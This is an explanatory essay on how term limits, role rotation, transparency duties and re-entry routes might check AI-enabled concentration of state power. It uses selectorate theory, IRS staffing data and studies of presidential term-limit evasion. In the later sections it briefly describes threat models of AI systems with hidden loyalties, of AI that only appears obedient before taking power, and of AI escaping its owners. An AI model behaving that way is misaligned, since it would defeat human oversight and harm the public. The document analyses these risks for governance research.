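# Institutional safeguards against AI-enabled concentration of state power: term limits, role rotation, transparency duties and re-entry routes

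## The problem and the four proposed safeguards

A government agency that employs thousands of people today could one day run with a few dozen officials, if AI systems took over most of its work. In a tax office, the systems would read the returns, choose which to audit, draft the letters and calculate the penalties, and the officials would approve the results. Those officials would hold the legal powers that the whole agency once exercised. They would be hard to replace, because the junior jobs in which their successors used to learn the work would be gone. Refusing to carry out their orders would also do little to stop them, because they would need almost nobody's cooperation.

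Researchers call this possibility AI-enabled concentration of power. Four of the proposed remedies are much older than AI: limits on how long a person may hold an office, regular rotation of officials between posts, duties to disclose what government does, and formal routes into government for people outside it. *Survivor Governance* (Wu, 2025) proposes all four together.

### Wu's argument

Shaoyuan Wu starts from the premise that AI can shrink the state's staff but not its political authority. AI can do a growing share of officials' work, especially work that is repetitive, rule-based and data-heavy, so clerical posts and the middle layers of the bureaucracy are most exposed. But an AI system cannot hold political authority. It cannot vote, answer for a decision or claim legitimacy. Wu cites the EU's AI Act, OECD and UNESCO principles and American administrative law for the view that a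 human must remain responsible for decisions that affect people's rights.

Some posts remain that no agency can automate or abolish, and Wu calls the people in them survivors. They include experts who check the AI systems, holders of offices that the law or constitution requires, people who carry heavy political or security responsibility, people whose experience nobody can write down, and people the state keeps on for continuity. They need not be the best governors, or even understand AI especially well. As their number falls, they deal more with one another, jobs circulate inside the group, and entry from outside gets harder. Wu also claims there is a "Shark Effect", in which officials under constant threat of displacement guard their positions, and a post that was indispensable for practical reasons turns into a privilege. Elections continue, but fewer people have any effective influence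 on what government does. Wu calls the result survivor governance, in which authority gathers in the shrinking group of officials whose posts AI cannot take over.

The weak step in the argument is the one from an indispensable post to an indispensable person. If the law requires a human being to sign every large tax penalty, the post of signatory becomes indispensable, but a minister could still quickly replace the person who holds it. The holder is safe only if something else is also true, such as that nobody else knows how to do the work, or that the holder has a say in who is considered for the post. Wu's list of survivors mixes the two, since it includes constitutional offices, which are posts, and uncodified experience, which belongs to a person. At best, the four safeguards stop one person, or one closed set of people, from becoming as necessary as the post, without making the post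 itself less necessary.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives a different account of where power ends up, modelled on the Chinese imperial court. Under the Tang dynasty, the eunuchs who carried urgent military business to the emperor began as messengers, then gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. They ended up deciding which problems he treated as pressing, although he kept the right to decide throughout. Niu expects retrieval, ranking and drafting software to occupy the same position, leaving officials who sign what it prepares with only formal authority. If that is right, a rule that replaces the official every few years may leave the real source of decisions unchanged. Wu's and Niu's accounts can both be true of one agency, most obviously where a survivor also controls how the software is set up. But reformers would focus on the officeholder under Wu's account and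 on the flow of documents under Niu's.

Wu's evidence is thin. The main example is the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which cut staff while it brought in generative AI tools, and Wu concedes that this does not show that AI caused the cuts. Later reporting suggests the IRS fits the theory poorly. FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump* gives a Treasury watchdog's count of 31,273 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, or 30% of the workforce (28% net of new hires). That left roughly 75,000 people, far more than a few dozen. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the watchdog later described the headcount as "consistent with historical staffing" levels. The head of the agency now wants an "AI-first IRS", but the agency made more than 4,000 hires in 2026, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get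 more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026).

Events also ran in the reverse order from Wu's model. The cuts came first, and the Treasury Secretary then promised that an "AI boom" would help to make up for them. A Government Accountability Office audit, summarised in FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*, found that even the chief technology officer's AI team had lost half its staff by May 2025, and that the office had paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 projects. An agency of a few dozen officials is still a hypothesis, and the best-documented recent case of a shrinking agency doesn't yet resemble it.

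*Survivor Governance*, a seven-page working paper by Wu, comes from a small research centre at a company called EPINOVA LLC. Wu writes in one sentence that "term limits, role rotation, transparency requirements, and formal re-entry pathways" can loosen the survivors' hold, and in another that the aim is to keep the group open rather than abolish it. The paper doesn't specify how long terms should be, which officials should rotate, who should read the disclosures, or who may return and to what positions. It doesn't test any of the four safeguards. Wu's follow-up, *Survivor Governance Risk Index (SGRI)*, proposes nine indicators of whether people exposed to automation keep their formal rights but lose political influence. It includes an illustrative calculation but no evidence on the safeguards. Any reason to trust them must therefore come from elsewhere, and mostly comes from governments staffed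 by people.

### Gradual closure and deliberate seizure

Wu describes a closure that nobody plans, in which agencies automate to save money, the circle of officials narrows as a result, and those still inside grow protective. Other writers worry about a leader who deliberately uses AI to take power.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by researchers who study the consequences of advanced AI, makes that case at length. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it (political scientists have studied this dependence in work on ruling coalitions and coups). A leader who replaced those people with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer face that resistance. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems to be deployed across the executive branch, where they must put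 presidential directives first and face only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let the plan proceed. The president in this scenario gains power by replacing staff, whereas Wu describes the loss of staff as a side effect.

*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes power grabs, economic forces and the erosion of people's ability to understand what is going on, and reports that the experts its staff consulted disagree about which matters most. *New 80k problem profile*, the post that introduced it, describes a further split among people who fear a deliberate seizure of power, some of whom picture the head of an AI company and others a head of state. On remedies, the profile says, "We don’t know yet what works, because so few people have tried anything."

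The difference affects how strong a safeguard has to be. Ordinary administration might be enough to hold officials who drift into a closed group to a rule, because they have not set out to defeat it, although on Wu's account they may come to resist it. A leader bent on seizing power will treat the same rule as an obstacle, and Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends. Forethought still expects these protections to help, partly because some can't be removed by one person, and partly because many people who might seize power would do so only if it were easy.

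Both dangers lead to entrenchment, in which officeholders make it impracticable to remove or replace them, whether or not they break the law. In most known cases, they don't openly break it. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, found that at least a third of the incumbents worldwide who reached the end of their prescribed term tried some strategy to stay. None ignored the constitution outright, and about two-thirds of the attempts involved trying to amend it.

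### The four safeguards

A term limit is a legal maximum on how long one person may hold an office. Sieg and Yoon's *Estimating Dynamic Games of Electoral Competition to Evaluate Term Limits* reports that in 2013 Florida, Ohio and other American states limited governors to two consecutive terms, Indiana and Oregon limited them to eight years in any twelve, and fourteen states had no limit. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, call such limits precommitments, because a political community gives up in advance its ability to keep a leader who may turn out to be popular. For elected leaders, the limit mainly guards against deliberate seizure. Wu's proposal would also need to apply term limits to appointed officials, such as the person who supervises an agency's AI, where the aim is to prevent gradual closure. Appointed officials more often have a fixed term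 of appointment, which may cap tenure, protect the holder against early dismissal, or both.

Role rotation moves officials between posts on a schedule or by rule. A company board, for example, may require its lead director to hand over to a colleague after a set number of years. The Society for Corporate Governance (2025) found that 18% of the companies in its survey had a term limit, rotation requirement or similar mechanism for the lead independent director or independent chair. In government, rotation works against gradual closure by preventing any one official from becoming the only person who knows how a post works.

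Rotation helps against a deliberate seizure of power only if it happens by rule, on a timetable the leader doesn't control. FedScoop reported that IRS management, as part of a reorganisation, involuntarily reassigned 1,143 of the agency's IT employees to the chief operating officer's staff. A leader with the same discretion over senior officials could scatter everyone who objected to an order.

The US Treasury's published inventory of its AI uses illustrates a transparency duty, a legal obligation to record or disclose what government does, here including its use of AI. The inventory is also an algorithm register, a published list of the automated systems that public bodies use. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* counted 129 uses across the department in January 2026, up from 54 a year earlier. The IRS accounted for 61 of the 129. The inventory describes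 individual tools, including an IRS tool, not yet deployed, that would check code for the agency's cloud infrastructure and that Treasury classes as "high-impact".

Transparency is the only one of Wu's four safeguards that is also among Forethought's main recommendations, which include rules on legitimate uses of AI, technical barriers to misuse and sharing AI capabilities among several parties. It makes sense against both dangers because outsiders can notice that a group is closing itself off when insiders take this for granted, and rivals can act against a power grab while there is still time. But disclosure works only if someone who reads it has the power to act on it.

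The last safeguard, a re-entry route, is a formal procedure by which people outside government, including those displaced by automation, can gain positions of authority. A civil-service examination open to any citizen is one example, if the posts it leads to carry some power. *'A team without a game plan'* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut about 1,400 IT jobs and that in November 2026 the people who had held them were still on staff, unsure what would happen to them. They were waiting for their employer to decide, which is not a re-entry route. The Government Accountability Office described the IRS rehiring some probationary employees and moving many of them from AI projects to other work, which does not meet the definition either.

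A re-entry route counters gradual closure more directly than the other safeguards do because, according to Wu, the survivors build barriers to entry. It offers much less protection against a leader who no longer needs staff. Such a leader could leave the route open but give the people who came through it no decisions to make.

### How to tell whether a safeguard works

If an official runs a tax agency's audit system under a six-year limit, compliance means that she leaves when the six years are up. Turnover means that somebody from outside her circle then runs the system. Restraint means that whoever runs it does not use audits to punish political opponents. A study can find any one of these without the other two, and it is easy to mistake evidence of compliance for evidence of restraint.

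A fair test of compliance with term limits has to use the limit in force when the president took office. Otherwise, a president who changes the constitution to allow a third term, and then serves one, would count as compliant. Most of the evasion attempts that Versteeg and colleagues counted involved constitutional amendment.

Staff turnover can be high without bringing new people into power. Almost a third of the IRS workforce left in a year, and a watchdog whose findings Heckman reported concluded that many of those who left were experienced employees. These departures need not have added anyone to the group with authority over the agency. Similarly, two remaining officials could satisfy a rotation rule by swapping posts every three years, without admitting anyone new.

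Even a real change of personnel may not improve conduct. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, describes one way it could make things worse. Governments that want to use AI accountably write down stable criteria and build repeatable checks around its decisions. Later officeholders can study those checks from the inside and learn how far they can go without triggering one. Peterson's argument rests on a formal model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Because it can happen, turnover cannot be treated as a substitute for restraint.

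Restraint is also the hardest of the three to observe. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with higher state capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly recorded AI failures than expected for their level of AI activity. Niu interprets this as competent administrations absorbing failures before the public sees them. But fewer actual failures would produce the same numbers, and Niu presents the comparison only as a plausibility check. Anyone who counts recorded abuses before and after a reform faces the same ambiguity.

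Findings from staffed governments also apply unevenly to an automated one. A departure date or a publication deadline means the same thing in both, though it is harder to enforce when fewer people carry out orders. Turnover means less in an automated agency, because its departing head leaves behind systems that may still follow the old instructions, instead of thousands of people with habits and loyalties of their own. Findings about restraint are even harder to apply, because some of the restraint that a study credits to a term limit or a rotation rule in a staffed government may have come from subordinates who could object.

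## How automation reduces the number of people a ruler depends on

Subordinates can restrain a ruler only if the ruler needs them, and they are more likely to do so if they would lose little by deserting. Selectorate theory, a formal account of how leaders keep office, represents both conditions as numbers. The core of the model appeared in 2002, and its fullest statement is the 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*.

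### Selectorate theory

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The winning coalition (W) is the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. The selectorate (S) is the larger pool of people eligible to join that coalition. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine how many of its members a leader needs. In an autocracy, the selectorate may be everyone with a certain military rank or a party card, and the winning coalition may be a handful of powerful people among them.

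Leaders buy support with public goods, such as the rule of law or national defence, which benefit everyone, and with private goods, such as monopolies and kickbacks, which go only to people the leader chooses. Suppose a leader has $1,000, enough to pay for a public good worth $20 to every resident. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, the cash comes to $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two are worth the same. A leader who needs fewer supporters therefore has less reason to govern well for everyone else.

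For a given coalition size, a larger selectorate makes it riskier for a supporter to desert the ruler. A challenger needs deserters to win and can promise them anything. Once in office, though, he will build his coalition from the people who suit him best, and in the model nobody knows beforehand who they will be. Each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of being included, so if the selectorate is large and the coalition small, a deserter will probably be left out.

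A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Let the leader spend her whole budget, R, on her supporters in equal shares, so that a supporter who stays receives R/W. Under a challenger who picks his coalition at random, the same person has a W/S chance of receiving R/W, which is worth R/S on average. Dividing the first amount by the second gives S/W, the advantage of loyalty. With R at 1,000,000, the figures are:

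| | S | W | Staying (R/W) | Deserting (R/S) | Advantage of loyalty (S/W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Only the coalition shrinks | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Both shrink | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the selectorate shrinks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The published model is more complicated because the leader can keep whatever she doesn't spend. The challenger can also reward his backers in the round he takes over, so the uncertainty is about later rounds. The direction of the result is the same, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that loyal supporters let a leader survive with less effort. In the simplified case, a leader at the starting point who only had to beat a deserter's prospects could keep each supporter for slightly more than 10, or about 10,000 of the million in total. With a coalition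 of 100, the total would be about 1,000.

The effect of automation depends on whether it shrinks the selectorate as well as the coalition, which depends on whose jobs it replaces. Wu expects clerical and middle-ranking posts to be automated first. In a one-party state or a military regime, the people in those posts are the pool from which a leader would draw replacements for a disloyal insider. Losing them shrinks S but leaves W roughly unchanged, so the advantage of loyalty drops from 100 to 10 and the insiders become harder for the leader to discipline. This is close to Wu's closed circle, in which the remaining officials are secure against everyone, including the ruler. People who fear a deliberate seizure of power worry about the opposite case, in which machines take over the coalition's own work and the ruler becomes secure against the insiders.

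When both groups shrink and the ratio returns to 100, the leader still has only 100 people to satisfy and can still do so cheaply with private rewards. Ordinary citizens are worse off in the third row of the table than in the first, even though the last column is identical. The theory also implies that a re-entry route strengthens the ruler if it opens the pool of eligible people while the coalition stays small, because every insider becomes easier to replace. To weaken the ruler, the route would have to lead to posts whose holders the ruler can't do without.

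Selectorate theory fits automation less well than its use in debates about AI suggests, because it counts the people who have a say in who rules, and most officials have no special say. A tax clerk in a democracy is one voter, and replacing her with software changes neither the size of the selectorate (S) nor the size of the winning coalition (W). Automation shrinks the winning coalition only where the cooperation of staff decides whether the leader stays. This is the case in many autocracies, and in a democracy whose leader tries to remain after losing an election or reaching a term limit. Until a democratic leader tries this, automation mainly changes what the leader can do with the office.

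### The dispute over the evidence

The 2003 book tested the theory on data from many countries and reported that coalition size predicted outcomes ranging from literacy to economic growth. Coalition size is also closely correlated with democracy (at about 0.8), so the tests had to show that it mattered separately. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found that the tests did not show this. The book's regressions included only the part of each country's democracy score that W and S could not account for. This attributed everything coalition size shared with democracy to coalition size, exactly as leaving democracy out would have done.

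Clarke and Stone reran the regressions with the actual scores. Of the 70 coefficients in the book's two core empirical chapters, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant with the opposite sign. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy compared with the smallest, a figure more than four times too large. Under the theory, government spending should rise with coalition size, but in the corrected estimate it fell.

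Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. Their new tests controlled for the other elements of democracy, and they maintained that coalition size does predict what governments provide. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (2013) because the measurements are very crude, as the theory's proponents acknowledge. In the data, W can take only five values and S only three.

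The most serious problem in applying the book's findings to automation is that W and W/S are correlated at 0.99 in its data, as Clarke and Stone mention in a footnote. Because they are statistically the same variable, nobody can use those data to test whether shrinking the selectorate along with the coalition cancels the effect, so the difference between the second and third rows of the table rests on the model alone.

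Gallagher and Hanson also object to the model's assumption that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things, so that only the number of supporters matters. If that were true, communist states should all resemble North Korea, with a narrow elite that does little for the population. China and Vietnam have narrow elites too, but both combined repression with rapid growth and large reductions in poverty. Several capitalist autocracies in East Asia also combined repression with rapid growth. Gallagher and Hanson conclude that the make-up of a coalition matters at least as much as its size. If they are right, the effect of automation will depend on which people a ruler still needs, as well as how many. A hundred security chiefs would make different demands from a hundred judges and auditors.

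Their later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), goes further and calls the theory a "blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule, partly because both groups are hard to identify in countries with no working rules for changing leaders. An AI-assisted seizure of power would put a country in that position. The theory is still useful for distinguishing how many supporters a ruler needs from how easily the ruler can replace them, which people tend to confuse, but it can't forecast what an automated state would do.

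### Loyalty and competence

A competent adviser gives a ruler better advice but is also better at judging when to betray him. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, model this as a game between a dictator and his chief minister, or vizier. A competent vizier can better tell which potential plotters are worth joining. Rulers therefore give up some competence for loyalty, especially when they are weak and vulnerable. Threatening the vizier helps only a little, because a dictator can punish treason only if he survives it.

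This trade-off gives the ruler's subjects some protection, because a dictator who fills his security service with mediocre loyalists makes it less effective. An AI system that was both capable and obedient would remove the need to choose between competence and loyalty. Plotters could not win it over with a promotion, and the ruler could run thousands of copies instead of finding thousands of people who were both able and trustworthy.

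The problem might return, however, with the people who build and maintain the system. A ruler can rarely check their work, and the more skilled they are, the better placed they are to make the system serve somebody else. Jason Anastasopoulos, who teaches public administration at the University of Georgia, said in an interview with Gultasli, *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that decisions made by AI could come to reflect the interests of the vendors who design it. The ruler would then depend on a few engineers instead of many officials. Whether this makes the ruler more secure depends on how easily the engineers can be replaced, which S/W was meant to measure.

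### Staff who are loyal to one person

In Forethought's view, the executives above these engineers could seize power themselves. In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought describes two dangers besides the open replacement of staff with loyal AI systems. Someone could build systems with a hidden loyalty, which would seem to serve the public while advancing a small group's interests. A few people could also have sole access to AI that far outperformed everyone else's at planning, persuasion or weapons development.

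Open loyalty has the most direct effect on how many people a ruler needs, and it could arise without a conspiracy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat from a rival rushes to buy military robots. The designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody clearly settles which takes priority when they conflict. In another, managers at an AI company decide that its systems should follow any legal instruction, because further ethical limits would hurt productivity. Both decisions have ordinary justifications, but they remove points at which a person might have refused.

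Forethought expects this to continue after a successful coup, when the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped. Allies might help anyway, because in the simplified model a supporter can do better by staying even when she will probably be replaced. Suppose she sees a probability *q* that the leader will replace her with a machine and leave her with nothing. Staying is then worth (1 − *q*) × R/W, and deserting is worth R/S, so she does better by deserting only if *q* is greater than 1 − W/S. At the starting point in the table, she should stay unless she is more than 99% sure of being replaced. If only the selectorate has shrunk, the threshold is 90%.

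That calculation makes the strong assumption that each supporter decides alone and faces a challenger who picks supporters at random. Supporters who acted together could demand guarantees from a challenger, or refuse to let the leader automate their posts. But they would have to act early, while they still had the power to refuse, and at that stage each step looks like ordinary modernisation.

All of this concerns AI well beyond the systems that existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025. The argument requires systems that outperform the best human experts in the relevant fields, and the dangers from open and hidden loyalty also require governments or armies to have put them to work. Forethought says that many researchers and industry leaders think such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, while acknowledging broad disagreement. Two of its proposed remedies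 would keep the number of necessary people from falling too far. It recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. (It also wants AI systems to refuse unlawful orders.)

### Citizens the state no longer needs

Most people are neither officials nor members of any winning coalition, but rulers have needed them too. Gallagher and Hanson point out that in the original selectorate model, the only power people outside the selectorate have is to work less if taxes get too high, which reduces the ruler's revenue.

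AI could remove a ruler's need for people's labour and cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably capable and willing to take part. According to the paper, this second reason is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens representation.

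In Kulveit and colleagues' account, this can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure. The winners then use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more automation. People could even get richer for a while as their influence declined. Unlike the coup Forethought describes, which leaves some person in control, gradual disempowerment could leave no human in control, and the officials who approved each step would lose their influence along with everyone else.

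Political influence may depend less on economic usefulness than this argument requires. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But they vote in states that still depend on workers, soldiers and clerks, so their influence doesn't show how long elections would continue to matter in a state that depended on nobody. The paper's figures suggest that the economic half of the process had not got far by the time of publication. It reports that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century. That share should fall if AI is making workers unnecessary on a large scale, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to drift towards zero.

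### Do officials restrain rulers, and is AI replacing them?

Nearly everything above depends on two premises: that a ruler who needs people is restrained by them, and that AI is reducing the number of people states need.

The first premise is true only with qualifications. A ruler who depends on thousands of supporters can still command their obedience. Selectorate theory explains that supporters dare not leave when the ruler's coalition is small and the pool of replacements is large. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states staffed entirely by people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that human staffing left people some influence and that systems which failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A would-be ruler also doesn't need most of the state to cooperate. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters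 could keep other forces from intervening. In such cases, most of the army and civil service either had no chance to resist or didn't take it.

Officials also restrain politicians in less dramatic ways. Legislators leave many decisions to agency experts because they lack the knowledge to make them, and the experts don't always decide as politicians would like. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli that politicians could remove this independence by choosing AI systems closer to their own preferences. He thinks this would centralise power and lose expertise that politicians don't have. An elected government might reply that officials who quietly resist its programme are a defect in democracy. Both can be right, because officials' discretion slows down legitimate orders as well as abusive ones, and a system that removes it will remove it for every later government too.

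Evidence for the second premise is scarce. Anastasopoulos said in the same interview that Joko Widodo, the former president of Indonesia, had replaced a few levels of the bureaucracy with AI systems, and that Keir Starmer was very interested in doing the same in Britain. He gave no number of posts for either country and described the general trend as partly aspirational. He expects pressure for such replacements to come from tight budgets and from voters who regard bureaucrats as useless, especially at the state and local levels in the United States. If he is right, governments will often cut staff for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and will present AI as the reason for the cuts or as a way to make up for them. The IRS cuts roughly fit that pattern.

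Staff cuts make a ruler less dependent on officials if software takes over the work, but more dependent on those who remain if nothing does. If an agency loses half its auditors and software does their work, the head of government can order as many audits as before, with half as many people in a position to refuse. If nothing replaces them, the head of government can order only about half as many audits, and each remaining auditor is harder to do without. The agency is then weaker but no easier to misuse. To show that AI had reduced a ruler's dependence on officials, a study would have to find the same work continuing with fewer people.

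Headcount can also overstate how much a ruler depends on an agency's staff. An agency might keep all its employees while software took over their decisions, and the ruler would then need those employees less. A better measure would be how much of the agency's work would stop if its staff refused to do it. By that measure, the IRS probably still depends heavily on its employees.

### Why AI might make autocrats less secure

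Some writers think that rulers who rely on AI will weaken themselves. In an interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos accepts that surveillance technology strengthens authoritarian control in the short run, but expects its errors to undermine that control later. A system that predicts who threatens the regime will flag some harmless people and miss some dangerous ones. At a given level of accuracy, reducing one kind of error increases the other. He calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

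Anastasopoulos gives the example of a system that correctly identifies 100 real opponents and wrongly flags 100,000 other people, so more than 99.9% of those it accuses are innocent. Authoritarian rule depends on people believing that the state will leave them alone if they comply, and the 100,000 have learned that it won't. The accusation turns some of them into opponents. The regime responds by raising the threshold for suspicion, misses real opponents, and lowers the threshold again. He calls this cycle "threshold whiplash".

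The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to informers and secret policemen, who accuse innocent people too. AI makes a regime less secure only if it makes more of these errors than the people it replaces, or makes them on a larger scale. A more accurate system would reduce both kinds of error. The calibration dilemma is about honest mistakes in prediction, so one of his supporting cases, which involved deliberate misuse of a health system, fits poorly. During a banking scandal in Henan province in China, people were falsely labelled COVID-positive to keep them from protesting, and the public outcry forced the government to retreat.

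Regional officials in China want the central government to think their areas are calm, so they play down signs of unrest, and their reports then become training data for the next AI system. A ruler therefore still depends on subordinates for accurate information about the country, even after automating much of their work. Replacing them with sensors and software might reduce the distortion, but only if the ruler trusts the people who run the sensors.

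In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, a work of legal theory, Veitch (2025) disputes the idea of loyal AI more directly. Authoritarian states control people through fear of punishment and through appeals to loyalty, honour and sacrifice. Neither works on software, because a state can't imprison an AI agent or frighten it into a confession, and any loyalty it displays is simulated. Veitch adds that AI agents can move across borders and multiply quickly, and concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

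The owner of a faulty AI system can control it without being able to punish it, by retraining it or switching it off. Veitch's conclusion depends on a further claim, that these systems will become autonomous enough to escape their owners, and the article asserts this more than it demonstrates it. Forethought considers the same possibility and finds little comfort in it. A coup carried out with AI that only appeared obedient might succeed until the systems took power for themselves, so the ruler would be insecure but the population would be no better off.

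Veitch also disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what will follow if AI leaves large numbers of people without economic value, as both expect. Veitch sees a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens as a danger to an authoritarian regime, while Kulveit and colleagues see people who have lost their influence over the state. People without jobs can't strike, but they can still protest in large numbers. The outcome then depends on whether the police and soldiers sent to disperse them are humans, who might refuse.

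## Term limits for elected leaders

Versteeg and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the presidents who have reached the end of their last permitted term since 2000 left office on time. Many of them still commanded the army and police on their last day, so the text of the constitution alone could not have removed them. They left because the consequences of staying had become too severe, or because they didn't want to stay.

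### How a limit works

A term limit is hard to break quietly because anyone can work out when a president must leave office, whereas a government can violate a guarantee of free speech and deny it. Versteeg and colleagues give the example of China, whose government routinely ignores the constitution's free-speech clause without amending it. To let Xi Jinping stay beyond ten years, however, the legislature formally removed the presidential limit in 2018, by 2,958 votes to two.

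The known end date of a president's term matters because a ruler's opponents have trouble acting together. Suppose 100,000 people in a capital would join a protest, but each will go only if she expects at least 50,000 others to go, because the police can easily arrest a small crowd. They may stay at home for years, even though they would all rather protest together. When the president's term expires and he doesn't leave, they have the same grievance on the same day, and each knows that the others have noticed. Political scientists call an event like this a focal point. It can also bring together opposition parties that normally compete with one another.

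*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (2013) presents a formal model of why leaders give up office. In one outcome, an incumbent who loses an election is sure to face a large protest if he stays, so he leaves at once and nobody needs to protest. In another, he is unsure how many people will protest, so he waits and leaves only if the crowd is large. The model concerns lost elections, but the reasoning also applies to an expired term, which is harder to dispute than a vote count.

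A limit also reduces what a leader can gain by capturing the state. Suppose it takes six years to fill the courts and main agencies with loyalists. A president who must leave after eight years would control them for two years, while one who expects to rule for thirty could expect to control them for twenty-four. With a limit, ambitious rivals inside the ruling party can also wait their turn instead of plotting a coup. But a limit that prevents one person's entrenchment can help a party entrench itself. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party governed for more than seventy years with a ban on re-election, which let it promise loyal members a future chance at office.

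All of this depends on the leader believing that the limit will hold. Once he has filled the courts with loyalists, he has more to lose by leaving and a better chance of getting the limit removed.

### Consecutive and lifetime limits

A consecutive limit makes a president leave after a set number of terms in a row but allows a return after a break, while a lifetime limit rules out any return. Some constitutional lawyers argue that leaders are more likely to obey a consecutive limit because they can hope to come back. But that hope also gives them a reason to control whoever holds the office in the meantime.

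Vladimir Putin stayed in power in Russia even though the constitution allowed only two consecutive presidential terms. In 2008 he became prime minister and backed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never run for office, as president. Putin kept control of the government and returned to the presidency in 2012. *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a July 2026 report by Grothe and Vaughan for Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, describes the constitutional amendments he obtained in 2020. They capped presidents at two terms in total but did not count terms already served, so he could remain president until 2036.

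A lifetime limit would have made Putin's four years as prime minister less useful, because everyone would have known that he could not return as president. But a lifetime limit also makes the last term more dangerous, since a leader who wants to stay in office has to overturn or evade the limit before the term ends. The wording of a limit can also leave gaps. The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, but the Yale law professor Akhil Reed Amar has argued that two politicians could swap the presidency and vice-presidency, allowing one of them to hold power for up to sixteen years without breaking that rule.

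### How presidents try to stay

Versteeg and colleagues studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose terms were due to expire between 2000 and August 2018. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of those who reached the end of their last term tried to stay in office, compared with a third worldwide. The survey records 60 attempts, about a quarter of 234, so the one-third figure presumably excludes leaders who never reached the limit. In 46 of these attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

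Forty attempts succeeded and twenty failed. The survey sorts them by the main method the president used:

| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Install a placeholder | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | 100% |
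| All | 60 | 40 | 67% |

Versteeg and colleagues give slightly different figures elsewhere in the essay. For example, they write in the introduction that about two-thirds of the delays succeeded, and they count five attempts instead of six when discussing placeholders. Every category except amendment is so small that one case can change its success rate considerably.

Leaders who want to stay beyond their term limit often seek a constitutional amendment because it makes staying legal. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again, and a referendum approved the change with 98.9% of the vote. The amendment limited presidents to two five-year terms but allowed Kagame an extra seven-year term first, so he could stay until 2034. A new constitution can have a similar effect if the courts agree that earlier terms no longer count.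 Courts in Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua removed limits more directly, partly by ruling that the limits violated rights in an international human rights treaty.

Delaying elections usually keeps a leader in office for only another year or two. The exception was Angola, where José Eduardo dos Santos should have left in 2002, at the end of a civil war. Angola held no presidential election until 2012, and by then a new constitution had restarted the count of his terms.

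The success rates don't show which method would work best for a given president, because powerful presidents and weaker ones choose different methods. All sixteen amendments that abolished limits entirely succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen that would have added one more term failed. A more modest proposal ought to be easier to pass. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that presidents who doubt they can abolish the limit ask for one extra term instead, so the modest proposals come from weaker leaders. (The categories aren't perfectly clean, since the failed attempt in Malawi began as a proposal for unlimited terms.)

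### Who has stopped them

In twelve of the fifteen failed attempts to amend the constitution, the president met unexpected resistance. Four of these presidents soon backed down, while the other eight pressed on, often by harassing and intimidating opponents. In Nigeria and Zambia, the president's own party turned against him. Courts blocked only one amendment. In 2010, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that Álvaro Uribe could not hold a referendum on a third term, and he stepped down, although some reports put his approval rating at 90%.

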